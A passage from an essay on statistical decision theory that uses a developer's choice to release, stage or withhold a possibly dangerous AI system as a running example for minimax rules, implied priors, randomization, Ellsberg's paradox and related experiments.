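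Still, the rule gives this strange result only when far more patients get one treatment than the other. In 1,100 tosses, a fair coin would almost never split them 1,000 to 100, and when the groups are equal, the rule picks the treatment with the higher success rate.

Priors other than the least favorable ones also rationalize the rule. One gives probability 1/2 to success rates of 28% for A and 72% for B, and probability 1/2 to the reverse. The gap is 0.44, as in the trial, and counting votes is still the Bayes rule. This prior is no easier to believe, because it excludes anything close to a 99% success rate for B. No plausible prior justifies even the single choice of A after these data, because a one-in-a-billion prior chance of success rates very close to the observed ones would be enough to favor B.

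### Less extreme data

Lim and Park looked for the same pattern in a real experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues (2020), who asked 500 Saudi men whether they supported women working outside the home. They then told half of the men how many of the others supported it, a number most had underestimated. Among those told, 32.0% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23.5% of the rest.

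Applied separately to subgroups of the men, the minimax-regret rule recommends withholding the information in 18 subgroups where a conventional significance test favors providing it. The test result is significant at the 5% level in two of these subgroups and only at the 10% level in the others. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. The rule counts 22 men in favor of providing the information (the 7 informed men who signed up and the 15 uninformed men who didn't) and the other 24 against.

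This is much weaker evidence against the rule than Stoye's case, because Lim and Park searched through many overlapping subgroups, and some differences will be significant by luck. The implied prior is also less absurd, since the least favorable gap for a group of 46 is about 0.11, within one standard error of the observed 0.17. One might disagree with the rule here for other reasons, but its prior does not get the size of the effect wildly wrong.

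A case with two studies is more troubling. A policymaker has estimates of a policy's effect from two other populations, each with a standard error of 1. The effect at home may differ from the effect in the first population by up to 2, and from the effect in the second by up to 1. With these figures, the minimax-regret rule gives the first study no weight and adopts the policy only if the second study's estimate is positive. Suppose the estimates are 5 and −0.05. The rule rejects the policy, although subtracting 1.96 for sampling error and 2 for the difference between populations from the first estimate still leaves an effect at home of at least 1.04.

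The reason is that Nature can make the first study uninformative. For example, one least favorable prior sets the effect in the first population to 0 whether the policy helps or harms people at home. A policymaker who believed this prior would have to dismiss a reading five standard errors from 0 as chance. Other least favorable priors fit the data better, but none allows an effect above about 3.1 in the first population, so chance must still have pushed the reading of 5 at least nearly two standard errors above the true effect.

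### Paying for consistency

Lim and Park propose a criterion that avoids these reversals. For each possible observation, the decision-maker names in advance a set of probabilities they would take seriously if it occurred, then chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss (or regret) over that set. To compare whole plans, the decision-maker also needs a forecast of how likely each observation is.

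Suppose the developer would put p between 0.05 and 0.2 after a clear result and between 0.5 and 0.9 after a flag. After a clear result, the worst-case expected loss is 20 for releasing and 38 for withholding. After a flag, it is 90 for releasing and 20 for withholding. The developer therefore plans to release after a clear result and withhold after a flag, and will still want to when the result arrives. The forecast of how often the test raises a flag doesn't affect this, because the developer can choose separately for each result.

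Lim and Park point out that the sets needn't come from a prior. They could be confidence intervals, for example, which would lead to treatment B in Stoye's case. An economist evaluating a cash-transfer program may have a good sense of what studies of such programs usually find without having a prior over everything that determines the results.

This only partly helps a developer who refuses to name probabilities. After either test result, their set would contain every p from 0 to 1, so under the criterion they would release with probability 2/7 in both cases. That plan is consistent, but only because it ignores the test from the beginning. To learn from the test and also keep to the plan, the developer has to rule out some values of p.

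### What Wald took a prior to be

Wald would probably have thought it misplaced to ask what the developer's real odds are. He defines a Bayes rule for the case in which a prior "exists and is known to the experimenter", wording that treats a prior as a fact about the world, like the share of defective items a factory produces. If there is no such fact, the experimenter has no hidden opinion for the least favorable prior to represent.

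As in 1939, priors interest Wald mainly because they help him prove theorems, and he is almost as detached about minimax rules. They seem reasonable to him when a prior is missing or unknown, but he also studies them because they help to prove complete class theorems. He writes that even a reader who doesn't want to behave as if Nature were hostile needs the theory of games for those theorems.

Giocoli calls Wald's approach to statistics behaviorist. Jerzy Neyman had earlier described the use of a test as "inductive behavior", which makes accepting a hypothesis an action rather than a belief. On this view, a prior is a useful label for a rule. The complete class theorem shows that only the labeled rules are worth considering, and the statistician can choose among them on other grounds, such as worst-case risk.

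The position is coherent, but it is little help to someone who must decide after seeing the data, because minimax alone doesn't determine what to do then.

### Does the theorem favor having a prior?

Others take the theorem as an argument for being a Bayesian. In his post *Complete Class*, Abram Demski calls it the best justification for Bayesian decision theory. The better-known justifications show that people who violate Bayesian principles can be exploited. In a *Dutch book* argument, a bookmaker offers someone with incoherent odds a set of bets that together are certain to lose that person money. In a *money pump*, someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry keeps paying to swap one for another.

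Demski objects that belief is not the same as willingness to bet, and that invented games with money are a poor reason to change a real decision. The complete class argument concerns the decision the person faces. If a developer's rule is inadmissible, another rule dominates it, and learning of that rule helps the developer instead of exploiting them.

As a commenter on the post pointed out, the theorem shows only that a prior fits the rule, not that anyone used a prior to find it. The commenter's example was Nash bargaining, a method for dividing gains that maximizes the product of what two people get. Suppose the possible gains x and y satisfy x + 2y = 10. The product is largest at x = 5 and y = 2.5. This division also maximizes the weighted sum x + 2y, so an observer could say that the bargainers gave the second person twice the weight of the first, even though they used no weights. The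 weights come from the slope of the line of possible divisions. If the line were 2x + y = 10, the observer would report the opposite weights.

The minimax developer's 2/7 and 9/14 are likewise slopes of the edges on which the minimax rules lie, and they differ because the test changed the edge. Demski replied to the commenter, "I basically agree with this criticism", and was interested in what alternative to Bayesian decision theory it might lead to.

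Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, make the criticism in general terms. Theorems of this kind show that a person whose choices fit no prior is disposed to choose a dominated option. They don't require the person to write down a prior or calculate with one, and they don't single out a particular prior. Clifton and DiGiovanni write that the prior that fits afterwards "might have nothing to do with the beliefs you consciously endorse."

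A person can have *imprecise probabilities*, which means a range instead of a single number, and use a rule to determine which plans the range permits. One such rule is Dynamic Strong Maximality, which protects the person from sure losses. The person then picks among the permitted plans on other grounds, perhaps by minimax regret or by moral rules.

Suppose the developer's range for p is 0.1 to 0.6. Releasing has the lower expected loss at the bottom of the range and withholding has it at the top, so a rule of this kind may permit both. If the developer withholds because of a promise to the public, an observer will infer that the developer believes p is at least 2/7. The developer does not believe this, since their range includes values on both sides of 2/7.

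Clifton and DiGiovanni think that beliefs need support from principles that don't depend on performance, such as Occam's razor, which gives less weight to more complicated hypotheses. When such principles don't settle a question, Clifton and DiGiovanni favor suspending judgment. The argument also counts against ordinary Bayesians, since avoiding dominated plans gives no one a reason to pick a precise prior and optimize for it.

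### Manski's objection

Much of the pressure toward a single prior comes from a demand for consistency that the economist Charles Manski rejects. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), he considers a farmer who must choose a crop without knowing future prices or yields. The usual case for maximizing expected utility relies on axioms about what the farmer would choose from every possible menu of crops, but the farmer has only one menu. Manski argues that advice should help the farmer do well in that choice, and that the only advice everyone should accept is to avoid dominated options. (If some probabilities are known, the farmer should also avoid options that those probabilities show to be worse at every level of profit.) On this view, maximizing expected utility is one of several acceptable methods.

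This answers part of the case against the minimax developer. The implied probability is 2/7 without the test and 9/14 with it, but the developer never faces both problems, because the test is either available or not. On Manski's view, a conflict between an actual choice and a hypothetical one is no reason to change the actual one.

The argument doesn't settle the case of the clear result, where the developer makes a plan and then faces the decision it was for, so both choices are real. Manski mostly limits the argument to single decisions and notes that, in a sequence of choices, later choices matter to earlier ones.

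Demski agrees with much of this paper, which became *Actualist rationality* (2011), but thinks Manski was wrong to dismiss the complete class theorem, because it meets Manski's own standard. The theorem uses one loss table and refers to no other menu. Under its conditions, a Bayesian with a suitable prior could choose any rule that Manski's advice to avoid dominated rules permits. Demski takes this as support for having a prior, while Manski thinks a farmer who has avoided the dominated crops has already done everything that rationality requires.

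In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), Manski accepts that Bayesian choices may be compelling if the prior is credible, but says that Bayesians have long struggled to explain how to find such a prior. He quotes the Bayesian statistician James Berger, who warned that an analysis can satisfy the axioms and still "be terrible in a practical sense if an inappropriate prior distribution is used."

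### Disowning the prior

Berger's warning also counts against those who quote it, because a bad prior does harm through the actions it leads to. A minimax rule that leads to the same actions does the same harm, whether or not anyone wrote the prior down. A planner who doesn't believe the implied odds therefore has a reason to reconsider the choice. This seems to be the strongest reply to those who dismiss implied odds as merely "as if".

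Suppose the developer chooses to withhold in the release table, then learns that withholding is the better choice only if p is at least 2/7. The developer objects that the chance of danger is more like 0.01. At that probability, withholding has an expected loss of 39.6 and releasing has an expected loss of 1. The developer could release after all, decide that p is higher than they first thought, or decide that the loss from releasing a dangerous system is at least 3,960 instead of 100. Otherwise, they need some other reason to accept an option whose expected loss, by their own estimate, is almost 40 times as high.

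This conflict comes from the developer's own opinion about p, not from the theorem, and the implied odds only make it visible. Withholding is admissible whatever the developer thinks about p, so no other action dominates it.

Savage used his axioms in much this way. According to Manski, he wanted them mainly to police his own decisions. When Savage noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as when he found a contradiction among his beliefs, and he could easily reverse one of the three preferences. The economist Ken Binmore describes a "massaging process" in which a person adjusts hypothetical choices until the probabilities they imply seem to reflect the person's beliefs fairly. Manski is agnostic about whether such exercises help people think, and says that only serious empirical research could settle it. That is fair, but the developer in the example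 can see without a theory of cognition that "one in a hundred" and "at least 2/7" can't both be right.

In Stoye's case, the planner could also easily act on this reply by amending the rule to choose B whenever the trial splits 1,000 to 100 and the success rates are 55% and 99%. Such data are so improbable under a fair coin that the amendment has practically no effect on the rule's worst-case regret, so the guarantee gives the planner no reason to insist on A.

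The reply works only if the planner rejects every rationalizing prior, not just the least favorable one. With the unavoidable harm of 50, for example, the least favorable prior is p = 1, but any p of at least 2/7 justifies withholding. A developer can therefore reject p = 1 and still hold beliefs that justify withholding.

It also requires an opinion about p, the probability of danger, because rejecting "at least 2/7" means judging that p is below 2/7. A developer whose range for p is 0.1 to 0.6 can't make that judgment, and neither can someone who, like Wald, thinks that there is no such probability. Neither has an estimate that the choice could conflict with, but neither can defend a later decision to release by saying that danger is unlikely.

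## Choices that cannot be left to chance

Asking whether a developer believes the prior that would justify their choice makes sense only if such a prior exists. The complete class theorem guarantees one for every admissible rule, but its proof assumes that the developer can randomize. A developer who can't or won't randomize can make a careful, moderate choice that no value of p would justify.

### A compromise without a prior

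Suppose the staged release costs 30 in both states, instead of the 25 assumed earlier:

| | Controllable | Dangerous | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full release** | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Staged release** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Withhold** | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The staged release has the smallest worst case of the three actions, so it is the minimax choice for a developer who doesn't randomize. For that developer, it also minimizes the maximum regret. It looks like a reasonable compromise between two extremes.

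But no p makes it the best action. It is better than a full release only when 100p > 30, or p > 0.3, and better than withholding only when 40(1 − p) > 30, or p < 0.25. No p meets both conditions, so at least one of the other two actions always has a lower expected loss. The smaller of their two expected losses is highest at p = 2/7, where it is 28.6, and is often much lower.

The minimax lottery from the original table, which releases with probability 2/7, has a risk of 28.6 in both states, so it beats the staged release whichever state holds. Any release probability between 0.25 and 0.3 does too. The staged release is therefore inadmissible if such lotteries are available. Without them, nothing dominates it, and it is admissible but has no implied odds. This example shows why *Complete Class* describes mixed strategies as much more central to the theorem than the known chances of each observation.

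The same thing happens at any cost between 28.6 and 40. At 39, the staged release is still barely the minimax action, but at every p it costs at least 10 more than the best alternative.

The choice may still reveal something about the developer's opinions. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) mentions planners who can give only lower and upper probabilities. Such a planner could pick the action whose worst expected result over that range is best, a criterion that economists call *maxmin expected utility*. If the developer's range for p is 0.2 to 0.4, the highest expected loss is 40 for a full release, 32 for withholding and 30 for the staged release, so the developer stages the release. The criterion favors the staged release only if the range extends below 0.25 and above 0.3. An outsider who knows that the developer uses this criterion and sees a staged release learns that the range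 includes all values from 0.25 to 0.3, but doesn't learn any odds.

Good evidence would also remove the problem. Following the original safety test has risks of 8 and 10, far below the staged release's 30, so the staged release is tempting mainly when the developer has to decide before such a test is available.

### Raiffa's coin

Economists have argued since 1961 about a bet with the same structure. Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black, the other with red and black in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black. No probability fits both preferences, because the first implies that red has a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn and the second implies that black does. This pattern is called *ambiguity aversion*.

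According to Zappia's *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (2015), Ellsberg tried such examples on faculty members at several universities and at RAND. Many kept to their choices after thinking about the axioms they were violating. Ellsberg counted Savage, who wrote the axioms, among those who violated them.

Howard Raiffa replied in the same journal symposium that anyone free to choose the color can toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. This bet wins half the time whichever color is drawn, so the unknown urn offers the same 50% chance as the known one. Raiffa had put the question to his students, who might at first offer $35 to bet on a color of their choice from the known urn but only $5 for the unknown one. He reported that once he mentioned the coin, they eventually offered as much for the second bet as for the first.

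With a small change, the bet matches the staged release. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) use a known urn with 49 white and 51 red balls and an unknown urn of green and yellow ones. A person can bet on white, green or yellow. White wins 49% of the time. Whatever the person believes about the unknown urn, either green or yellow must have at least a 50% chance, so white is never the best bet. White is the only one of the three with a guaranteed chance above zero, but tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow guarantees a 50% chance, one percentage point more than white.

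Ellsberg accepted this arithmetic. In his 1962 doctoral thesis, later published as *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (Ellsberg, 2001), he answered that the people in his examples could not choose both the urn and the color. Someone offered only a bet on red from the unknown urn can't toss a coin to choose the color. He guessed that Raiffa's students would go back to offering about $5 for that bet on its own.

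This reply is right about his examples, but it doesn't justify the staged release. If a regulator forbids withholding, for instance, the developer can no longer mix it with a full release. But the staged release is then better than a full release for every p above 0.3, so some priors rationalize it. No prior does so only when withholding and full release are both available, and in that case the developer can toss a coin between them.

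### Different preferences, the same choices

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, generalized Raiffa's reply. (Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty without known probabilities.) If a person can randomize, carries out whatever the chance device selects, and never picks an option that another one beats in every state, then by Wald's theorem they always choose as some expected-utility maximizer could, even if their rule is minimax.

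A minimax developer and an expected-utility maximizer can make the same choice but have different preferences. In the table above, the minimax developer strictly prefers the lottery, with a worst case of 28.6, to either action it might select. An expected-utility maximizer never has such a preference. But at p = 2/7 the maximizer is indifferent among all three and might pick the lottery too, so an outsider who sees only the choice can't tell which of the two made it. An earlier working paper, *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty*, concludes that if people can throw dice, an experimenter can test only whether they use expected utility for lotteries with known chances, whatever options are offered.

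According to Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, the result requires that the person can randomize, can commit to the outcome, and believes that randomizing removes the effects of the uncertainty. The first condition is easy to meet, since almost everyone has a coin, but the other two are controversial.

### After the coin lands

Suppose the developer uses the lottery and it selects "release". The worst case is now 100 for releasing and 30 for the staged release, so a developer who applies minimax again will want to switch to the staged release. The same is true if the lottery selects "withhold", which has a worst case of 40.

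Tossing again would look even better, because a fresh lottery has a worst-case expected loss of 28.6. But the same difficulty arises after the second toss and every later one. Kuzmics and colleagues describe this endless sequence in the bet on the urns and note that the person may give up and bet on white after all. An expected-utility maximizer with p = 2/7 has no reason to toss again or to switch, because both actions have an expected loss of 28.6.

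The difficulty resembles the one after a clear test result, and an outside auditor could again enforce the plan. Without such enforcement, the developer can't rely on the guarantee of 28.6, and the staged release may be the best plan it can expect to carry out.

Ellsberg thought he didn't need an enforcer. John Pratt had objected that someone who let a coin toss choose their bet on the unknown urn would soon regret it, and would pay a dollar to switch to the known urn once the coin had landed. Ellsberg answered that he wouldn't pay anything. He imagined a statistician who would pay $30 for a sealed envelope containing one of two bets on the unknown urn, but $40 if a coin toss had determined which envelope was on offer. After opening the envelope, the statistician wouldn't pay even ten cents to exchange the bet for one on the known urn.

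The reason is that the statistician knows that a coin selected the bet. Always accepting the bet the coin selects will win very close to half the time over many trials, and Ellsberg would bet on that at long odds. He would make no such prediction about always betting on red from unknown urns.

This attitude is coherent and lets someone commit without giving anything up. Oddly, though, a developer who shared it would release a system because a lottery had selected that action, yet refuse to release the same system on the same evidence if there had been no lottery. This would be hard to explain to people the system later harmed.

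### Which comes first, the coin or the state

Saito's other doubt concerns the order in which people evaluate a lottery. Raiffa took each possible ball in turn and averaged over the two sides of the coin. One can also take each side of the coin in turn and consider the uncertainty that remains. After heads, the person holds a bet on red from an unknown urn, and after tails, a bet on black from the same urn, and neither bet is safer than it was before the toss.

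On the release table, averaging the lottery's losses within each state gives an expected loss of 28.6 in both states, which is lower than the staged release's 30. Averaging the worst cases of the actions the lottery might select gives 57.1, almost twice the staged release's figure, because there is a 2/7 chance of an action whose worst case is 100 and a 5/7 chance of one whose worst case is 40.

Saito considers both evaluations legitimate and combines them, with weight δ on the first and 1 − δ on the second. The weight δ represents how far the person believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty. For a developer who regards every p as possible, the lottery's value is 57.1 − 28.6δ, which is below 30 only if δ is more than 0.95. If p is between 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.75. A fairly small doubt about the lottery can therefore make the developer prefer the staged release.

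The order may also depend on the facts. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model a person who thinks Nature settles part of the uncertainty before the person moves and the rest afterwards. Randomizing may then remove only some of the ambiguity, which on the release table would put the lottery's value between 28.6 and 57.1.

Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, go further and model people who dislike randomizing before the state is settled. Their example is a person who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing. A bet on the temperature in Athens requires thinking about one unfamiliar city. A coin toss between that bet and a similar one on Beijing requires thinking about both, and the person still ends up with an ambiguous bet on one of them. This reason is weaker for the release table, where both actions depend on the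 same unknown fact.

The weight of the objection from timing depends on whether the state is settled before the lottery takes place. It is settled if the developer has finished training the system and the danger lies in the system itself. If the system is dangerous, the chance of losing 100 is then 2/7, regardless of how one views the order of events. The first evaluation, which follows Wald's definition of risk, seems right in this case. The second is right if someone can respond to the lottery's result. For example, if the danger comes from attackers who wait to see whether the developer releases the system, the lottery doesn't hide anything from them, and the relevant figure is 57.1.

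Ellsberg had a related complaint about the word "dominance". In answering another of Raiffa's arguments, he counted every combination of coin and ball as a separate state. With the states counted that way, the lottery on the release table has losses of 0, 40, 100 and 0, the staged release has a loss of 30 in all four states, and neither dominates the other. The case for the lottery depends on averaging over the coin first. But that step is hard to object to, because the table's utility scale already relies on averaging over known chances.

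### An experiment with urns

Arguments about what a reasonable person would do with a coin depend partly on what people choose once they understand the options. Kuzmics and colleagues tested this in 2018 and 2020 with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each student made one bet on the urns with white, green and yellow balls and received $5 for turning up, plus $10 for a correct guess.

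In some groups, the students could choose only a color. Others had a fourth option, to let a coin toss select green or yellow. Another student drew the balls and then tossed the coin, and the experimenters placed the bet accordingly. This option met the requirement of commitment and fixed the order of events, with the ball drawn before the toss.

Some groups also watched short videos that contained no new facts about the urns. One explained Raiffa's argument by taking each color of ball in turn. The other took each side of the coin in turn and pointed out that no known chance of winning followed from either. In the groups without the fourth option, the videos referred to an imaginary coin that students could toss in their heads. The share of students who bet on white was as follows:

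| | Without the coin option | With the coin option |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% of 58 | 37% of 54 |
| Video for the coin | 27% of 44 | 29% of 48 |
| Video against the coin | Not tested | 41% of 44 |
| Both videos | 58% of 60 | 23% of 56 |

After both videos, students were more likely to bet on white if they had no coin option and less likely if they had one. Betting on white is dominated only when the coin option is available. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people, on reflection, find ambiguity aversion appealing but do not want to pick a dominated option. If so, they would value a way to commit themselves to a lottery.

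The evidence for this is only suggestive. The rise from 45% to 58% could easily be chance, and the fall from 37% to 23% narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). The difference between 58% and 23% is very unlikely to be chance, but Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. Their interpretation is also complicated by the students who watched only the video in favor of the coin, because about the same share of them bet on white with the coin option as without it. Students seem to have found an imaginary coin about as persuasive as a real one until they heard the argument against it.

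Even with the coin option and both videos, 23% of students bet on white, which none of the standard models of ambiguity aversion allows. Models in which timing matters can't explain it either, since the students knew the toss would come last. Confusion probably explains some of these bets. The low stakes may also contribute, because betting on white instead of the coin reduces the chance of winning $10 by one percentage point, which is worth ten cents. A developer who picked the staged release over the lottery would also give up a small share, 1.4 out of 30, but the stakes would be much larger, and nobody has run the experiment with decisions of that size.

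### Evidence that contains a coin

A person may not need a coin if the data are random in the right way. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, showed 27 students two draws, with replacement, from the unknown urn before the bet took effect. Each student had to say in advance which color to bet on after each of the four possible sequences.

The most common plan, which 13 students chose, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each. This plan is dominated. Whatever the urn contains, "green then yellow" and "yellow then green" are equally likely, so betting on green after the first sequence and on yellow after the second is equivalent to tossing a fair coin. When the draws are mixed, this wins half the time, whereas betting on white wins 49% of the time.

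Of the 27 students, 18 chose dominated plans and the other nine chose plans that suit some prior, so none chose an undominated plan that had no prior. The students made all their choices before the draws, so none could change their mind afterward. With so few students, the true share of dominated plans could be anywhere from 46% to 83%. Still, the result suggests that people often overlook a lottery that the evidence already provides.

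The developer might have one as well. Suppose that seven independent runs of a test on the same system produce exactly one alarm. The alarm is equally likely to have come in any of the seven runs, whether or not the system is dangerous. Releasing if it came in the first two runs and withholding otherwise is a lottery with a release probability of exactly 2/7. (The number of alarms is evidence about the system, but the position of the one alarm is not.)

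Financial markets provide a more natural case. A *limit order* is an instruction to buy or sell an asset only if its price reaches a stated level. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, study a more general kind that specifies how much to trade at each possible price. They show that such orders can make a lottery unnecessary.

In the simplest example, an asset will be worth either −1 or 1, and a trader may buy or sell at most one unit. A trader who thinks the probability of 1 is somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4 puts the asset's expected value between −0.5 and 0.5. If the trader already knows the price and judges each choice by its worst case, the best choice at any price in that range is not to trade. Other economists have used this reasoning to explain why many people own no shares. An expected-utility maximizer who cares only about the average gain would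 not refuse to trade over a whole range of prices, because a single probability gives the asset one expected value. That trader would buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one.

Now suppose that the trader places an order before the price is known, and that the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the asset's final value. Under the cautious order, the trader buys below −0.5, sells above 0.5 and does nothing in between. Under a second order, the trader buys at any price below 0 and sells at any price above 0. The second order adds a one-unit purchase a quarter of the time, at an average price of −0.25, and a one-unit sale a quarter of the time, at an average price of 0.25. These extra trades balance on average, so the asset's final value cancels out. The second order's expected gain is therefore 0.125 higher than the cautious order's, whether the asset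 is worth −1 or 1.

The second order therefore dominates the cautious one, and the trader never has to toss a coin because the price already varies enough. The main theorem extends this to traders who dislike risk and to prices that contain information. A limit order that is not optimal for any belief is strictly worse, in every state, than some other single limit order. If the trader starts with a set of probabilities, as in maxmin expected utility, the belief that fits the chosen order is an average of probabilities in that set (or a limit of such averages). In the example, the implied probability would therefore lie between 1/4 and 3/4, so the trader could not dismiss it as absurd.

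Traders who use limit orders thus make choices that have implied odds, while the choices of traders whose market lets them respond only to a known price may not. This again depends on commitment, since someone who waits for the price and then considers the worst case will abstain. The result also excludes models like those of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, in which people may pick a dominated option.

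### Splitting a decision

A government that decides once whether to allow an AI system has no range of prices to use and may not want to draw lots, but it might be able to divide the policy. Suppose a regulator decides for seven regions, each accounting for a seventh of every loss in the table. It allows the system in two regions and withholds it from the other five. If the system is controllable, five regions go without its benefits, for a loss of 5/7 × 40 = 28.6. If it is dangerous, two regions are harmed, for a loss of 2/7 × 100 = 28.6.

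The split gives the regulator the same figures as the lottery, but for certain, so there is no random draw whose result the regulator could refuse to follow. It beats the staged release, at 30, in both states. Choosing the split also again implies particular odds, because it is optimal only at p = 2/7.

A split can replace a lottery only under fairly strict conditions. One is that the regulator can choose a suitable share. A share between 25% and 30% beats the staged release, but with three equal firms, the smallest share above zero is a third. Allowing the system in one firm gives losses of 26.7 and 33.3, so the staged release still has the smaller worst case and no prior that rationalizes it.

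The harm also has to stay where the system is released. A staged release might have a loss of 30 in both states because harm spreads. If a developer releases a system to a quarter of its users, the remaining three quarters lose benefits worth 30 when the system is controllable. When it is dangerous, the users who have it suffer a loss of 25, and damage to everyone else could easily add 5. Suppose a region without the system suffers a fraction k of the harm in a region that has it. If k is more than 1/15, no split is at least as good as the staged release in both states.

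In an extreme case, a dangerous system copies itself across the internet and does the same harm wherever it was first released. Releasing it in two regions then produces a loss of 100 if it is dangerous and 28.6 if it is controllable. A full release also produces a loss of 100 in the dangerous state but 0 in the controllable one, so it dominates the two-region release. A lottery over the whole country still has a risk of 28.6 in both states, because it prevents the release 5/7 of the time.

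Another problem arises if the regions or firms face different unknowns. Suppose seven firms have each built their own system, and some of the systems may be dangerous while others are not. If the regulator approves two particular firms, the worst case is that their systems are dangerous and the other five are controllable. The total loss is then 2/7 × 100 + 5/7 × 40 = 57.1. Choosing the two firms by lot lowers the worst-case expected loss back to 28.6, because every system then has a 2/7 chance of release, whether or not it is dangerous. A fixed split can therefore replace a lottery if all the firms have the same system, but if the systems differ, the regulator still has to choose the firms by lot.

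The loss from a split can also be lower than the average. If the five regions without the system could help the other two recover, the loss from a dangerous system might be 15 instead of 28.6. A split would then be better than any lottery between full release and withholding. It might be the best policy for a range of values of p, as the staged release was when its loss was 25.

When a policy is indivisible, only an actual lottery can reduce the worst-case risk to 28.6. If the system is dangerous, the lottery gives the country a 2/7 chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss. On the table's utility scale, that chance is exactly as bad as a sure loss of 28.6, which answers the objection that the country never actually loses 28.6. A planner who would rather accept a sure loss of 30 than face that chance has entered too small a number for the catastrophe.

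A more serious objection is that people might lose trust in a regulator that decided a question of public safety by chance. If the damage to trust adds more than about 1.4 on the table's scale, the lottery's total loss exceeds 30 in both states. The staged release is then no longer dominated, but it is still not the best choice at any p.

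## Infinite states, unlimited losses and unlisted possibilities

A developer who is willing to toss a coin can still make a choice that no prior explains. The complete class theorem also requires a finite list of states and a finite loss in every cell of the table, and many real problems meet neither condition.

### A mean that could be anything

The standard example is the earlier problem of estimating a normal mean θ from a single reading X, where reporting X has a risk of 1 at every θ. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayes estimate is τ²X/(1 + τ²), which pulls the reading toward zero. Its average risk is τ²/(1 + τ²).

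This average is a lower bound on the minimax value, as it would be under any prior. It is 0.9999 for τ = 100 and approaches 1 as τ grows. No rule can therefore have a worst-case risk below 1, so reporting the reading is minimax.

But no prior has a Bayes risk of exactly 1. If one did, reporting the reading X would be a Bayes rule for it, so under squared error the mean of θ given X would always equal X. For a normal reading, that mean is X + m′(X)/m(X), where m is the density of the reading averaged over the prior and m′ is its slope. The mean could equal X everywhere only if m were flat, but m must integrate to 1, and a flat function on the whole line integrates to either zero or infinity.

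So this minimax rule is admissible, but it has no least favorable prior and is not optimal under any other prior either. Reporting the reading does not commit someone to any odds about θ.

A prior can also be missing when the states lie in a short interval. Suppose a developer watches one run of a system and estimates its failure rate, knowing only that the rate is above 0 and at most 1. The developer always answers "zero", even if the run fails. This rule is admissible because any other rule does worse when the true rate is small enough. It isn't a Bayes rule, because an average of positive rates is always positive. If zero were added to the possible rates, the rule would be Bayes for the prior that puts all its probability on zero. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) discusses a slightly different form of this example.

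### Limits and improper priors

Statisticians have tried to keep the link between admissible rules and priors by loosening the definition of a Bayes rule. One way is to include limits of Bayes rules. For example, reporting the reading is the limit of τ²X/(1 + τ²) as τ grows. The results that Duanmu and Roy survey include a theorem by Lawrence Brown that applies to squared error here. Under its conditions, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules for priors on finitely many states.

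A limit of this kind doesn't determine any odds. The chance that θ is positive is 1/2 under all the normal priors centered at 0. If we center each prior at τ instead, the Bayes estimate becomes (τ²X + τ)/(1 + τ²). It also approaches X as τ grows, and its average risk is the same as before, but the chance that θ is positive is now 84% for every τ. If we center the priors at −τ, the estimate still approaches X, but the chance is 16%.

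The other way is to use an *improper prior*, a set of weights whose total is infinite. If every value of θ gets the same weight, Bayes' theorem still works as a formula and gives a normal curve with mean X and variance 1, so the estimate is X. Jerome Sacks pointed this out in 1963 and asked when a limit of Bayes rules is also the Bayes rule for some set of weights like this. Later theorems show that for a large class of models with suitable convex losses, every admissible estimate is the Bayes rule for some set of weights, whose total may be finite or infinite.

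An improper prior with equal weights does give odds between bounded ranges. For example, it makes θ twice as likely to be between 0 and 2 as between 2 and 3. But the odds that θ is in a given bounded range, rather than anywhere else, are a finite number to infinity. The odds that θ is positive are infinity to infinity, which is undefined, so the prior gives no odds on whether an effect is harmful when that depends on the sign of θ.

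### A minimax rule that another rule dominates

Suppose there are k independent readings, each with variance 1 and its own unknown mean, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Reporting the readings has a risk of k in every state, and it is minimax for the same reason as before. But Charles Stein proved in 1956 that it is inadmissible when k is three or more.

Willard James and Stein later found a simple rule that dominates it. Add up the squares of the readings, call the total S, and multiply every reading by 1 − (k − 2)/S. The risk of this rule is

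k − (k − 2)² × (the average of 1/S).

If all the means are zero, the average of 1/S is 1/(k − 2), so the risk is k − (k − 2) = 2, however many means there are. With 100 means, reporting the readings has a risk of 100. The advantage shrinks as the means move away from zero, but it never disappears. With ten means:

| Value of every mean | Risk of reporting the readings | Risk of the James–Stein rule |
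|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 |

The James–Stein risk approaches 10 as the means grow, so neither rule can guarantee a risk below 10. Minimax therefore ranks the two rules equally, even though James–Stein has lower risk in every state.

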